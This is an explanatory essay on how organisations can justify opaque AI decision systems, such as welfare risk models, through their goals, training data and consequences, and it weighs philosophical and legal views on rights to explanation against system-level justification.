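# Justifying AI Systems That Cannot Be Fully Explained: Accountability Through Goals, Data and Consequences

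## Explanation, justification and accountability: the basic ideas

An AI system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Welfare agencies, banks and health insurers use opaque systems to help decide who gets money, care or closer scrutiny, and the people affected often want an explanation that nobody can fully give. One response is to insist on systems that people can follow, and another is to ask whether the organisation using a system can justify it by what it was built to achieve, the data it was trained on and the effects it has. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how far such a justification can go, partly because "explanation", "justification" and "accountability" are often used interchangeably although they mean different things.

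### A benefit check

A hypothetical city agency receives 2,000 applications for a benefit, 400 of which contain an irregularity. The agency does not know which ones and cannot investigate them all, so it uses an opaque model that flags 400 applications for investigation. Of those, 240 contain an irregularity and 160 do not.

| | Irregularity | No irregularity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 160 | 400 |
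| Not flagged | 160 | 1,440 | 1,600 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

If the agency had drawn 400 applications at random, it would have expected to find about 80 irregularities, because one application in five has one. The model finds three times as many. It also misses 160 irregularities, and it leads the agency to investigate 160 people whose applications were in order, which is one in ten of all such applicants. Each applicant is usually called a decision subject, the person a decision is about. The agency is called the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and is accountable for it.

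The case closely resembles systems in use. Many US states use predictive models to pick cases for review in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the simulation study that reports this, uses public audit data and describes its risk model in enough detail to show what people do when they train one.

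### How people train a model

People begin with a goal, which for the states is to pay the right amount more often. They have a financial reason to meet it, because from October 2027 a state whose payment error rate is 6% or higher must pay part of its benefit costs itself.

Before a model can be trained to help an agency "pay the right amount", someone must turn that goal into a measurable quantity, called the training target. In Chohlas-Wood's model, the target is whether a household's benefit differed from the correct amount by more than a set tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year. This includes both underpayments and overpayments, whether they result from a caseworker's typing error or an applicant's undisclosed job, so a high score does not measure dishonesty. An agency that used the same scores to choose people for fraud investigation would be using a target defined for a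 different goal.

The data come from monthly audits. State officials draw a random sample of households that receive SNAP, and auditors re-examine the files and interview the participants again. This produces a set of past cases with known answers. The model's inputs include household size, income, shelter expenses and the time since the household's last approval. The public files leave out households that the auditors found ineligible, so a model trained on them has no examples of that group.

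The computer then fits the model by repeatedly making predictions for the past cases, comparing them with the auditors' answers and adjusting the model to reduce the difference. The technique here, gradient-boosted decision trees, builds a series of small branching rules, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs to produce a probability. People choose the technique and its settings, but they don't write the resulting rules.

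Finally, people test the model on cases it has not seen. Chohlas-Wood trained a model on cases from 2022 and 2023, then used it to rank the 2024 cases from highest to lowest predicted risk for evaluation. Reviewers work down such a list as far as the agency's staffing allows, and even a case near the top may contain no error.

Almost all of this would fit into a short memo in ordinary language, except the pattern the model learned for turning a household's details into a score.

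The choice of target is easy to get wrong, even when it can be described. In child-welfare screening, a worker wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody intervenes, but the records show what happened after past decisions, including decisions to intervene. Let *X* be what the worker knows about a case and *Y* the recorded outcome. A model trained on all the records learns E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome under past practice, but the worker needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y*(0) is the outcome without intervention. The model can therefore predict the records accurately and still give low risk scores to children who did well because they got help. One remedy is to train only on cases where nobody intervened. This works if *X* captures whatever influenced both the past decisions and the outcome, and if some cases of every relevant kind went without intervention.

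AI models now make some of these choices. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child-welfare, healthcare and employment settings. Without a hint, none of the six earlier models handled the problem of past decisions in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses, but in 78% of employment responses. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%. Some responses mentioned the problem in prose but did not correct it in the code. Analysts may not catch such errors. In a study that Zhang and Coston cite, experts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of design choices. So "the agency chose this target" may mean only that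 someone at the agency accepted a suggestion. People can still read and question the target, and the agency still has to answer for it.

### Where opacity comes from

People can't understand AI systems for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone distinguishes between technical complexity, a lack of expertise and deliberate secrecy.

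Only secrecy is directly a choice, made when the agency's supplier refuses to release the model's error rates or the agency itself withholds them from applicants. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) calls this "shallow opacity", where the institution could find out why the system produced its output but tells the applicant only that "the system has decided". When the problem is a gap in expertise, the knowledge exists, but the applicant and her lawyer lack the statistical training to use it. An independent expert can close much of that gap.

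Complexity is harder to remove. Even the engineers who build large neural networks often cannot say why a given input led to a given output. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of such networks fully, has moved much of its effort to work that could help safety within about 18 months. This does not prove that full understanding is impossible, but a deployer cannot count on having it today. Researchers offer post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method to approximate a system after it has produced an output, but the reliability of these explanations is disputed. A deployer also has some say over complexity when it chooses what kind of model to buy.

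Organisations that keep a system secret usually say that disclosure would expose trade secrets or let people game the system. Cofone argues that the worry about gaming holds only when people can change the thing disclosed, can do so with little effort or expense, and would not improve their real standing by doing so. In the benefit check, an applicant who learned that the model gives great weight to one box on the form might fill in that box differently. But a blanket refusal to disclose also withholds information that nobody can game, such as the figure of 160 wrong flags.

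A company can also use a system's complexity as an excuse for secrecy. The insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay, and for years it fought to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on its internal AI review board, all of which people can read without having to follow the model's calculations.

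### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of how or why a system in fact produced an output. A justification gives reasons showing that the system, or one of its decisions, is acceptable by some standard. Someone who asks "why?" may want either one. Müller suggests that a person who asks why a bank refused her a credit card wants reasons that would make the refusal right, not just a list of causes.

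Philosophers make a related distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration that led someone to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivated the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and an honest minister may act for that reason. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. Her motive explains why she introduced the tax but does not justify it, though the tax may still be good policy.

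An opaque model puts the agency in an odd version of this position. The agency may have good normative reasons for investigating an application even though nobody can say what led the model to flag it. Suppose a flag points to a mismatch between a pay slip and the wage on the form. The mismatch is a reason to investigate, and an investigator can confirm it without knowing how the model found it. Chohlas-Wood simulates a tool of roughly this kind alongside the risk model. A bare risk score gives the investigator much less, because it indicates that something may be wrong but not what. Conversely, a complete trace of the calculation might show that a postcode tipped the score, which would explain the flag without justifying it.

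The Chancellor's case also shows why people who already have a justification may still want to know the motive. A minister who backs a good tax for a corrupt reason will probably drop it when her husband sells his shares. A model that performs well for reasons nobody knows may likewise stop doing so when circumstances change, and nobody will know when to expect it. The analogy has limits, because it is doubtful that a risk model has motives. Müller thinks that expecting an AI system to explain its own reasoning would credit it with far more moral autonomy than people now do. On this view, the humans who use the system need to be able to explain their own decisions.

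Normative reasons can also conflict. The 240 irregularities count in favour of the check and the 160 needless investigations count against it, so a justification has to show that the reasons in favour are stronger. The 160 investigations are also hard to judge, because those applications contained no irregularities, but as far as the agency knew, each flagged application had a 60% chance of containing one. Philosophers disagree about whether what someone ought to do depends on all the facts or on what that person knew. An agency will naturally prefer to be judged on what it knew, but then it also matters how hard it tried to find out more.

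### Accountability

Good reasons are of limited use to an applicant unless someone has to give them to her, and accountability creates that obligation. The standard account comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

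Each part of the definition excludes something. An agency that publishes a report voluntarily is not meeting an obligation. Publishing error rates on a website makes an agency transparent, but does not ensure that any particular forum will examine them. Consulting claimants before buying the model lets them participate in the decision, whereas accountability in this sense comes afterward. The consequences need not be formal penalties. Bovens counts bad publicity, and includes ombudsmen who cannot punish anyone but often get wrongs corrected.

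The actor must explain its *conduct*. In the benefit check, the actor is the agency, not the model. The agency can explain why it wanted a model, which target it accepted, what the tests showed and what its investigators do with a flag, even if nobody can trace how the model produced any single score. But its conduct also includes investigating this applicant and not her neighbour, and the agency may be able to explain that choice only by citing the score, without being able to say why the model gave it.

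A Dutch court acted as a forum of this kind in 2020, when it ruled on *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), a government system for detecting welfare fraud. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI was unlawful because it violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) call the ruling one of the first of its kind and find that it confirms the importance of transparency when governments use personal data. They also caution that the ruling depends on the circumstances of the case and has little bearing on automated fraud detection in general.

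### Practices and the acts within them

The SyRI court ruled on the legislation behind a whole system. A claimant who objects to one investigation raises a different question, and the American philosopher John Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, explained why the two questions may have different answers. Rawls imagines a son who asks his father why a man called J went to jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty, which justifies the punishment by J's past conduct. When the son asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father says that it protects good people from bad ones, which justifies the institution by its future effects. Rawls argues that a legislator must give the second kind of justification, but a judge must give the first and may not justify a decision by the institution's benefits.

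Rawls defends utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangements are those with the best results overall, against the charge that it would permit framing an innocent man to deter crime. He replies that one has to describe the whole institution that would allow this, which he calls "telishment". Under telishment, officials may arrange the conviction of an innocent person whenever they think society would gain. Nobody could check these officials, and citizens would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they would be next. Such an institution would almost certainly do more harm than good. Similarly, the practice of promising is useful because it does not let people break their word whenever doing so would be best on the whole.

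A system-level justification defends the agency's general practice of using the model. The agency can point to the 240 irregularities, but it must also count the 160 wrong flags as part of that practice. Under one proposal, design publicity, the agency would publish its goal, its target and evidence of how well it meets them. A decision-level justification defends one decision to the person it affects. If an applicant asks why investigators came to her door and the agency replies that the model triples the yield of random checks, it has answered like a legislator defending a general practice, although she asked for the kind of reasons a judge gives for a decision in a particular case.

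The parallel with punishment is imperfect. Criminal law ties a penalty to guilt, so the judge can always cite a past offence. An investigation is not a penalty, and the rules of a benefit check could tie it to the score alone. Under such rules, "Your application was among the 400 with the highest scores" would be a complete answer, much as "your number came up" is in a random audit. One of the main points in dispute is whether rules that allow such a limited answer are acceptable, which depends on how much an investigation burdens the person investigated.

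Someone who wants to challenge the check without seeing inside the model can question its goal, asking whether the agency should be pursuing it and whether the training target accurately represents it. She can question the data, asking where the past cases came from and whom they leave out. She can also question the consequences, including how many errors there are, how serious they are and how they are distributed across groups. An agency that does badly on one of these may be able to fix the problem with a better target or newer data. If it can defend none of them, it has no system-level justification. It must then be decided whether the agency has to stop using the model, or whether reasons specific to a single case could still justify acting on its output.

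## The view that people are owed an explanation

Suppose the city agency publishes its goal, its training target, the source of its past cases and its error figures. An applicant still can't find out why the model picked her, and the agency doesn't know either. Several philosophers hold that the agency owes something more, even if its error figures are good. They disagree about what it owes and to whom, but few ask for a full trace of the model's calculations.

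### What an explanation lets a person do

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex, its developer kept it secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

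Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions they cannot avoid. On the account of rights she adopts, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and a proposed right must pass three tests: it must protect an important interest that many people share and that is under threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

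The interest in question is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to act effectively under their rules. People exercise it when they comment on a proposed rule, plan their conduct to satisfy an existing one, or get a mistaken decision corrected. It matters most in hierarchies that people can't realistically leave, such as a welfare agency or a criminal court. Punishment, for example, is legitimate only if people had a chance to learn the rules and comply with them, and opaque rules and algorithms take that chance away.

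Evidence of wrongdoing, such as an audit, may be cheaper to provide than an explanation, but it may not protect people as well. Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, who applied for a string of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, took personality tests and got none of the jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Nobody gave him an explanation, but his father, a retired lawyer, used the result to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have that kind of legal help. Someone who learns that she was turned down for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treated it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one, so she needs to be told the supposed reason before she can challenge it.

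On this view, a person affected by a decision needs to know the rule and the main reasons for applying it. Vredenburgh calls this a "normative explanation", and it overlaps with what other writers call a justification. People who want to plan also need general facts about what leads to the outcome, such as which financial habits make borrowers more likely to repay. Neither kind of information describes how a system reached a particular decision. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system, known as Robodebt, that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their notices without knowing how the system had handled their own files.

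Robodebt is a convenient example because its faulty rule can be stated in one sentence, unlike the pattern in a model built from hundreds of small decision trees. For such models, Vredenburgh relies on simpler approximations, which she says can be produced cheaply. This is the weakest step in her argument, because later evidence shows that post-hoc explanations can mislead people. She also proposes providing free experts to help people use the explanations they receive. People lacked such help when Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks. They received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document was missing.

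The right to an explanation becomes stricter if approximations and experts are not enough to satisfy it. When the stakes are high and a decision harms people or concerns something they are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that leave them unable to learn how to comply. It is unclear whether the benefit check is such a procedure. Applicants can learn the rules for the benefit itself and fill in the form honestly. But the 160 people whom the agency investigated needlessly had done that, and nothing in the published rules could have told them how to avoid an investigation. The argument is therefore strongest if the investigation is itself a serious burden, for instance because the agency suspends payments until it ends.

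### What the public must be able to see

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the person affected by a decision. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI gives more of this power to fewer people. COMPAS, for example, is a secret commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The head of the company that owns it could influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

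The next premise is that good results alone do not make power acceptable. Those who hold power must also keep within limits and follow proper procedures, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy. They must also have authority, which comes from the authorisation of the people they have power over. These conditions apply even to a benign dictator, unless an overwhelming moral need overrides them.

The last premise is that neither condition can be met in secret. Lazar imagines a town that selects 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies each of them privately and keeps no record. A constable who orders a resident to pick up litter cannot show that she may give the order, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. Similarly, people do not have an equal relationship with officials if they cannot tell whether those officials treat them as equals. A reasonably competent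 citizen must therefore be able to find out whether officials use their power legitimately and with authority, so officials must explain how they decide.

One can object that officials might have authority even if nobody can tell that they do. If someone later found a list of the constables, many people would say that the constables had had authority all along but couldn't prove it. A weaker premise may be enough, though. Citizens cannot hold officials to limits if they cannot find out whether the officials kept to them, and that alone gives citizens a strong claim to information.

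Lazar denies that a justification alone is enough. It may show that a decision was good, but not how officials reached it or whether they had the right to make it. He also answers a common objection from medicine, that most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. In that case, researchers can verify the treatment in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and patients and doctors want the same result. The benefit check is only partly like this. The agency can compare flags with what its investigators later find, but an applicant and the people investigating her don't have the same interests.

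An agency can provide most of the explanation Lazar asks for even when its model is opaque. He wants to know which rules a system applies, what data it was trained on, who authorised its use, and whether a small change in the input would have reversed the output. The agency can test the last point by changing one entry on a form and running the model again. Lazar also accepts an explanation of the whole decision system in place of one for every decision. Where disclosure would let people game the system, he accepts giving the details to elected representatives instead.

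The agency will find it harder to show that the model responds to things that ought to matter. Lazar compares a community governed by models that nobody understands to a person who makes every choice by horoscope. The choices may turn out well by luck, but that person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices for reasons they understand and endorse. Lazar treats self-determination as a matter of degree, so his argument counts against opaque systems without ruling them out.

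The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure draws a firmer conclusion from public reason, an idea in Rawls's later work. Citizens of a free society disagree deeply about religion and morality, so those who exercise power over them should offer reasons that people with different outlooks could accept. Organisations exercise this kind of power when they automate decisions about people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities, and they can't offer acceptable reasons if they have none. Maclure therefore wants the law to oblige them to show that they can explain and justify these decisions. They may not need a more interpretable model to do this, because Maclure thinks social and institutional answers are often more trustworthy than technical ones. One example would be a rule that a caseworker must review each flag and write down her own grounds for an investigation.

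Public reason can also support a more modest duty. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) requires a decision-maker to give the people affected reasons for the design and operation of its system, and to face some sanction if those reasons are inadequate. The agency could give such reasons without explaining any single flag. For example, it could say that the model finds three times as many irregularities as random selection, which people of any religion or none can understand and weigh. Maclure's stricter duty needs the further premise that people are entitled to acceptable reasons for each application of a rule as well as for the rule itself.

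### What the decision-maker must know

In the arguments so far, an explanation matters because someone outside the agency needs it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) object instead to how the agency itself makes decisions. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, they argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern knowledge and evidence, and others concern how the decision-maker takes the person into account in acting. Automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties, which is a strong but not always decisive reason against using an opaque system.

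In its discussion of evidence, *What we owe to decision-subjects* covers accuracy, ignoring available evidence and relying on morally inadmissible evidence. In the benefit check, an agency that does not know what moved the score could commit a fault of each kind. Suppose an applicant's form records a recent redundancy that fully explains her drop in income, but the model gives it no weight. Or suppose the model has learned to use some combination of postcode and household size as a stand-in for ethnicity. The agency cannot tell whether it has ignored good evidence or used evidence it had no right to use. It may have failed to consider her properly even if the flag is right and she never asks about it. Telling her that 60% of flagged applications contain an irregularity would not repair this failure.

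It is less clear how much consideration the agency owes her at this stage. If it chose names at random, it would consider nobody individually, yet few people object to random audits. A defender of the duties can answer that selecting her for a high score marks her as a likely problem, which a random draw would not do. The agency can reply that its investigator will consider her file fully before anyone changes her benefit. That holds only if investigators do so in practice, and one who trusts the score too much may look only for evidence that confirms it.

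*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* also argues from the needs of decision-makers, and addresses people who think only accuracy matters. The strategy is promising because a sceptic who cares only about good outcomes must still care whether officials can use a model's outputs well.

### Choosing a model that people can follow

These disputes would matter much less if agencies could avoid opaque models without giving up much. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin believes they usually can. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly, over opaque models with post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, so any useful approximation must sometimes be wrong. If it is wrong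 a tenth of the time, users don't know in which cases. Rudin also calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate.

Her best-known evidence is a comparison of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, COMPAS and the list had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

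This comparison shows that COMPAS's secrecy and 130 factors did not make it more accurate, but it does not test a simple model against a powerful learned one. Experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Studies she cites come closer to such a test, finding that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Her team gained much more from being able to read a model's results, notice false assumptions and fix the data.

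The argument dates from 2018 and 2019, and parts of it hold up better than others. It was always strongest for structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns for age or income. For images, Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains, and claimed only that designers could build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Text falls between the two. The New York project drew on free-text repair tickets, which people can turn into meaningful columns, but much of what a modern language model does with a document cannot be reduced to a few columns. For large models in general, the choice Rudin recommends is mostly unavailable, because no short list of rules can do what these models do.

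Rudin's argument still applies to a benefit check, because the check uses tabular data. Boosted decision trees, the technique in Chohlas-Wood's simulation, are among the complex methods that she says often perform no better than simple ones on such data. The agency can test this by training both kinds of model on its past cases. Suppose a short rule list also flags 400 applications and gets 232 right. The agency would miss eight more irregularities and investigate eight more people needlessly, but it could tell every applicant it picked exactly why. Many people would accept that exchange. If the rule list found only 160 irregularities, 80 more applicants would face a needless investigation so that others could have an explanation, and the choice would be much harder.

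### The strict view in official statements

In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took a position close to Rudin's. In its report, *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, the committee said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can generate a full and satisfactory explanation for its decisions. It accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. Parliamentary committees can only make recommendations, so the report did not create a legal rule.

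The French Constitutional Council's decision 2018-765 DC, from June 2018, does bind public authorities. The decision upheld a data protection law that let public bodies make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. It did so on the understanding that the body responsible must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council therefore concluded that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and approval.

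The French rule is narrower than a ban on opaque systems. A model that stays fixed after training does not revise its own rules, although an agency that could not say how the model treated a given applicant would still struggle to meet the duty to explain. The rule also applies only to decisions based solely on an algorithm. In the benefit check, a person decides whether the applicant loses her benefit, so the agency could argue that the rule does not apply. The applicant could answer that choosing her for investigation was already a decision.

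European Union law requires less detail. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises, Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This seems closer to Vredenburgh's high-level explanations than to the House of Lords standard. EU data protection law also contains older rules on automated decisions, which the EU's Court of Justice has applied to credit scores.

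### The comparison with human decision-makers

Human officials can't fully explain themselves either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) reviews evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems, and Zerilli and colleagues worry that regulators hold AI to a standard that people could not meet. A caseworker who says she opened an investigation because of a missing pay slip may sincerely believe it and still be wrong about what influenced her. People ask her for ordinary, practical reasons rather than an account of her brain activity, and Zerilli and colleagues think justification belongs at this level.

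In defence of explanation, Lazar replies that an institution can explain a human decision without access to anyone's private thoughts. It can show which procedure officials followed, what evidence they had and whether they treated like cases alike. Maclure argues that comparing a mind with a neural network, each in isolation, overlooks the social side of human reasoning. Officials draft, consult, answer colleagues and face appeals, and these practices expose poor reasons even when introspection does not. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that people can often explain a human decision from the norms and habits around it, even if the person who made it cannot.

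Giving reasons can also change what people do next. Once the caseworker has said that she investigates missing pay slips, her colleagues will expect her to treat the next such file the same way, and she has some incentive to do so. A post-hoc explanation has no such effect on the model it describes. Günther and Kasirzadeh go further and defend a double standard, arguing that in some situations algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do.

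The objection succeeds against anyone who demands a complete causal account of a machine's output, since no one can give such an account of a person's decision. It is much weaker against Vredenburgh, Lazar or Maclure, who ask for rules, reasons and procedures that well-run institutions already provide. The comparison also depends on what the model replaces. If the agency's caseworkers picked files on a hunch and recorded nothing, an opaque model with published error rates might leave applicants better informed than the caseworkers did.

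### Whom explanations empower

Other critics doubt that a general right to explanation should be the goal. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the reasons people want explanations call for something difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems, and considers focusing on outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

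The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk shares the worry about opaque government but thinks that the usual remedies can make people more dependent. One of these is the counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have changed the outcome. An immigration service might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit if she had had more money in the bank. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk (2025) agrees that this helps the applicant get what she wants, but argues that it doesn't show her why the change matters or what other changes would have worked. She has to take the advice on trust, which gives whoever selects it power over her. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to move home or start mental health treatment if they want their child back. The parents could hardly refuse, and they would have no way to question why these changes matter. Human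 caseworkers make similar demands, but parents can argue with them.

Publishing technical details makes people depend on experts, who often work for the companies that build the systems. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about a tool that scores the risk to children reported to its welfare service. The county released information about the method and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagreed. One commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias, while other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, which staff had reduced because they mistrusted its recommendations. Pamuk objects that the debate stayed largely among academics, and that county officials never publicly defended the choices behind the tool to the families it affects most.

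Pamuk proposes instead that officials publicly justify the system as a whole. They would have to say why it optimises one measure rather than another, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from its use. Citizens could then challenge them through hearings, legislatures, the press or protest. This differs from Vredenburgh's proposal, which gives a right to individuals, and from Lazar's, which Pamuk reads as checking systems against established procedural standards. She thinks citizens should settle the standards politically, because a new system can create winners and losers whom existing law does not protect.

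Pamuk's clearest example is the formula the British government used to assign grades for A-levels, England's main school-leaving exams, after it cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. By her account, the formula was properly authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, so it would have passed Lazar's tests. The public still rejected it once people could see how the aim of preventing grade inflation had caused those losses, and the head of the exams regulator resigned. Lazar can reply that he also requires power to serve justified ends, and the formula may have failed that requirement.

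Pamuk acknowledges that the formula was not a machine learning model. People could trace its results to particular design choices. With a learned model, officials might be able to report who lost out without being able to say which choice caused the loss. Pamuk also accepts that public justification works only with an engaged public and effective ways to sanction officials. She wants it to supplement court challenges over individual rights.

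## The view that a system can be justified as a whole

Other writers put more weight than Pamuk does on defending a system as a whole. They argue that strong evidence about a system can justify relying on its outputs even if nobody can explain any of them. Some look mainly at results, while others think results mean little until someone has defended the goal behind them and how people measured it.

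### Evidence before theory

Doctors treated pain with aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to argue that people should not demand explanations from medical AI that doctors often can't give for their own treatments. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, so trial results are often more trustworthy than the theory behind a treatment.

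Relying on theories has also harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He concludes that patients will suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate system because people can understand it, unless it brings another benefit that makes up for the errors.

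His own requirements are strict. Regulators would approve a system for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Before hospitals used it, researchers would test it on data from varied settings and compare it with current practice in a trial.

A well-known pneumonia model, which had the same problem as child-welfare screening, shows why the limit to specific tasks matters. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. Critics argue from this that people must be able to read a model. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and misleading only as a guide to who could do without it. He would restrict the model to the task its data can support. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a readable model makes that easier.

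In the benefit check, London's approach would require the agency to investigate some applications that the model did not flag, because otherwise it would never find out about the irregularities that the model missed. A random sample of 200 unflagged applications would contain about 20 with irregularities. Gathering this evidence would also mean about 180 more needless investigations, which would burden applicants as well as the agency.

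The comparison with medicine is limited, as Lazar suggests in reply to the medical objection. A patient accepts the risks of lithium for the sake of her own health, but the wrongly flagged applicants bear a burden for the public's benefit without being asked for their consent. Trials can show how often the model is right, but the agency must also justify imposing the burden of its errors on these people.

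### Whether people need interpretability at all

Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a single "black box problem" to solve. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that words such as "interpretable" and "explicable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical method has made an algorithm interpretable or explicable. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they treat it as the goal, they will overlook other ways of getting what they want.

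An agency can check whether its model burdens one ethnic group more than another by comparing how often it wrongly flags people in each group. Reading the model's rules might not reveal this, because rules that never mention ethnicity can still produce unequal errors. Krishnan seems to be right about this purpose, but she would have to make the case separately for every other purpose that interpretability serves. For example, Vredenburgh's right to explanation protects an applicant's ability to represent her own interests, and she cannot learn how to do that from an audit of error rates.

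The philosopher Scott Robbins sees a problem with the demand for explanations. One purpose of an explanation is to let people check that a system relied on acceptable considerations, and to do this they have to know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins asks why people who already know this would use machine learning, since they could write ordinary rules based on those considerations, and the rules would be easy to explain.

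One reply is that people may know which factors are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A caseworker may be sure that income, shelter costs and the time since the last approval are proper grounds for choosing a file. She probably can't say whether a $200 rise in income matters more than an extra year since the last approval, or how the two combine. A model can learn this from past cases, and she can still object if an explanation shows that it relied on the applicant's surname. This reply works well for a benefit form with a few dozen named entries, but less well for a model that reads scanned letters, because nobody has a list of the factors it might use.

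### Reliability in place of transparency

Without explanations, people need another account of when they may believe an output. Juan Durán, a philosopher of science, calls his account computational reliabilism. It builds on an older theory by Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) applies this to AI, arguing that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm is one that would give true outputs most of the time across a suitable range of cases. A good record so far is therefore evidence of reliability but does not guarantee it.

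Durán looks for three further kinds of evidence. The first is technical performance, including error rates and how well the system works in new conditions. The second is whether the developers properly translated the field's concepts and knowledge into the system. The third is whether a wider community has tested, debated and replicated the results. None of these guarantees reliability on its own, and their importance varies with the setting.

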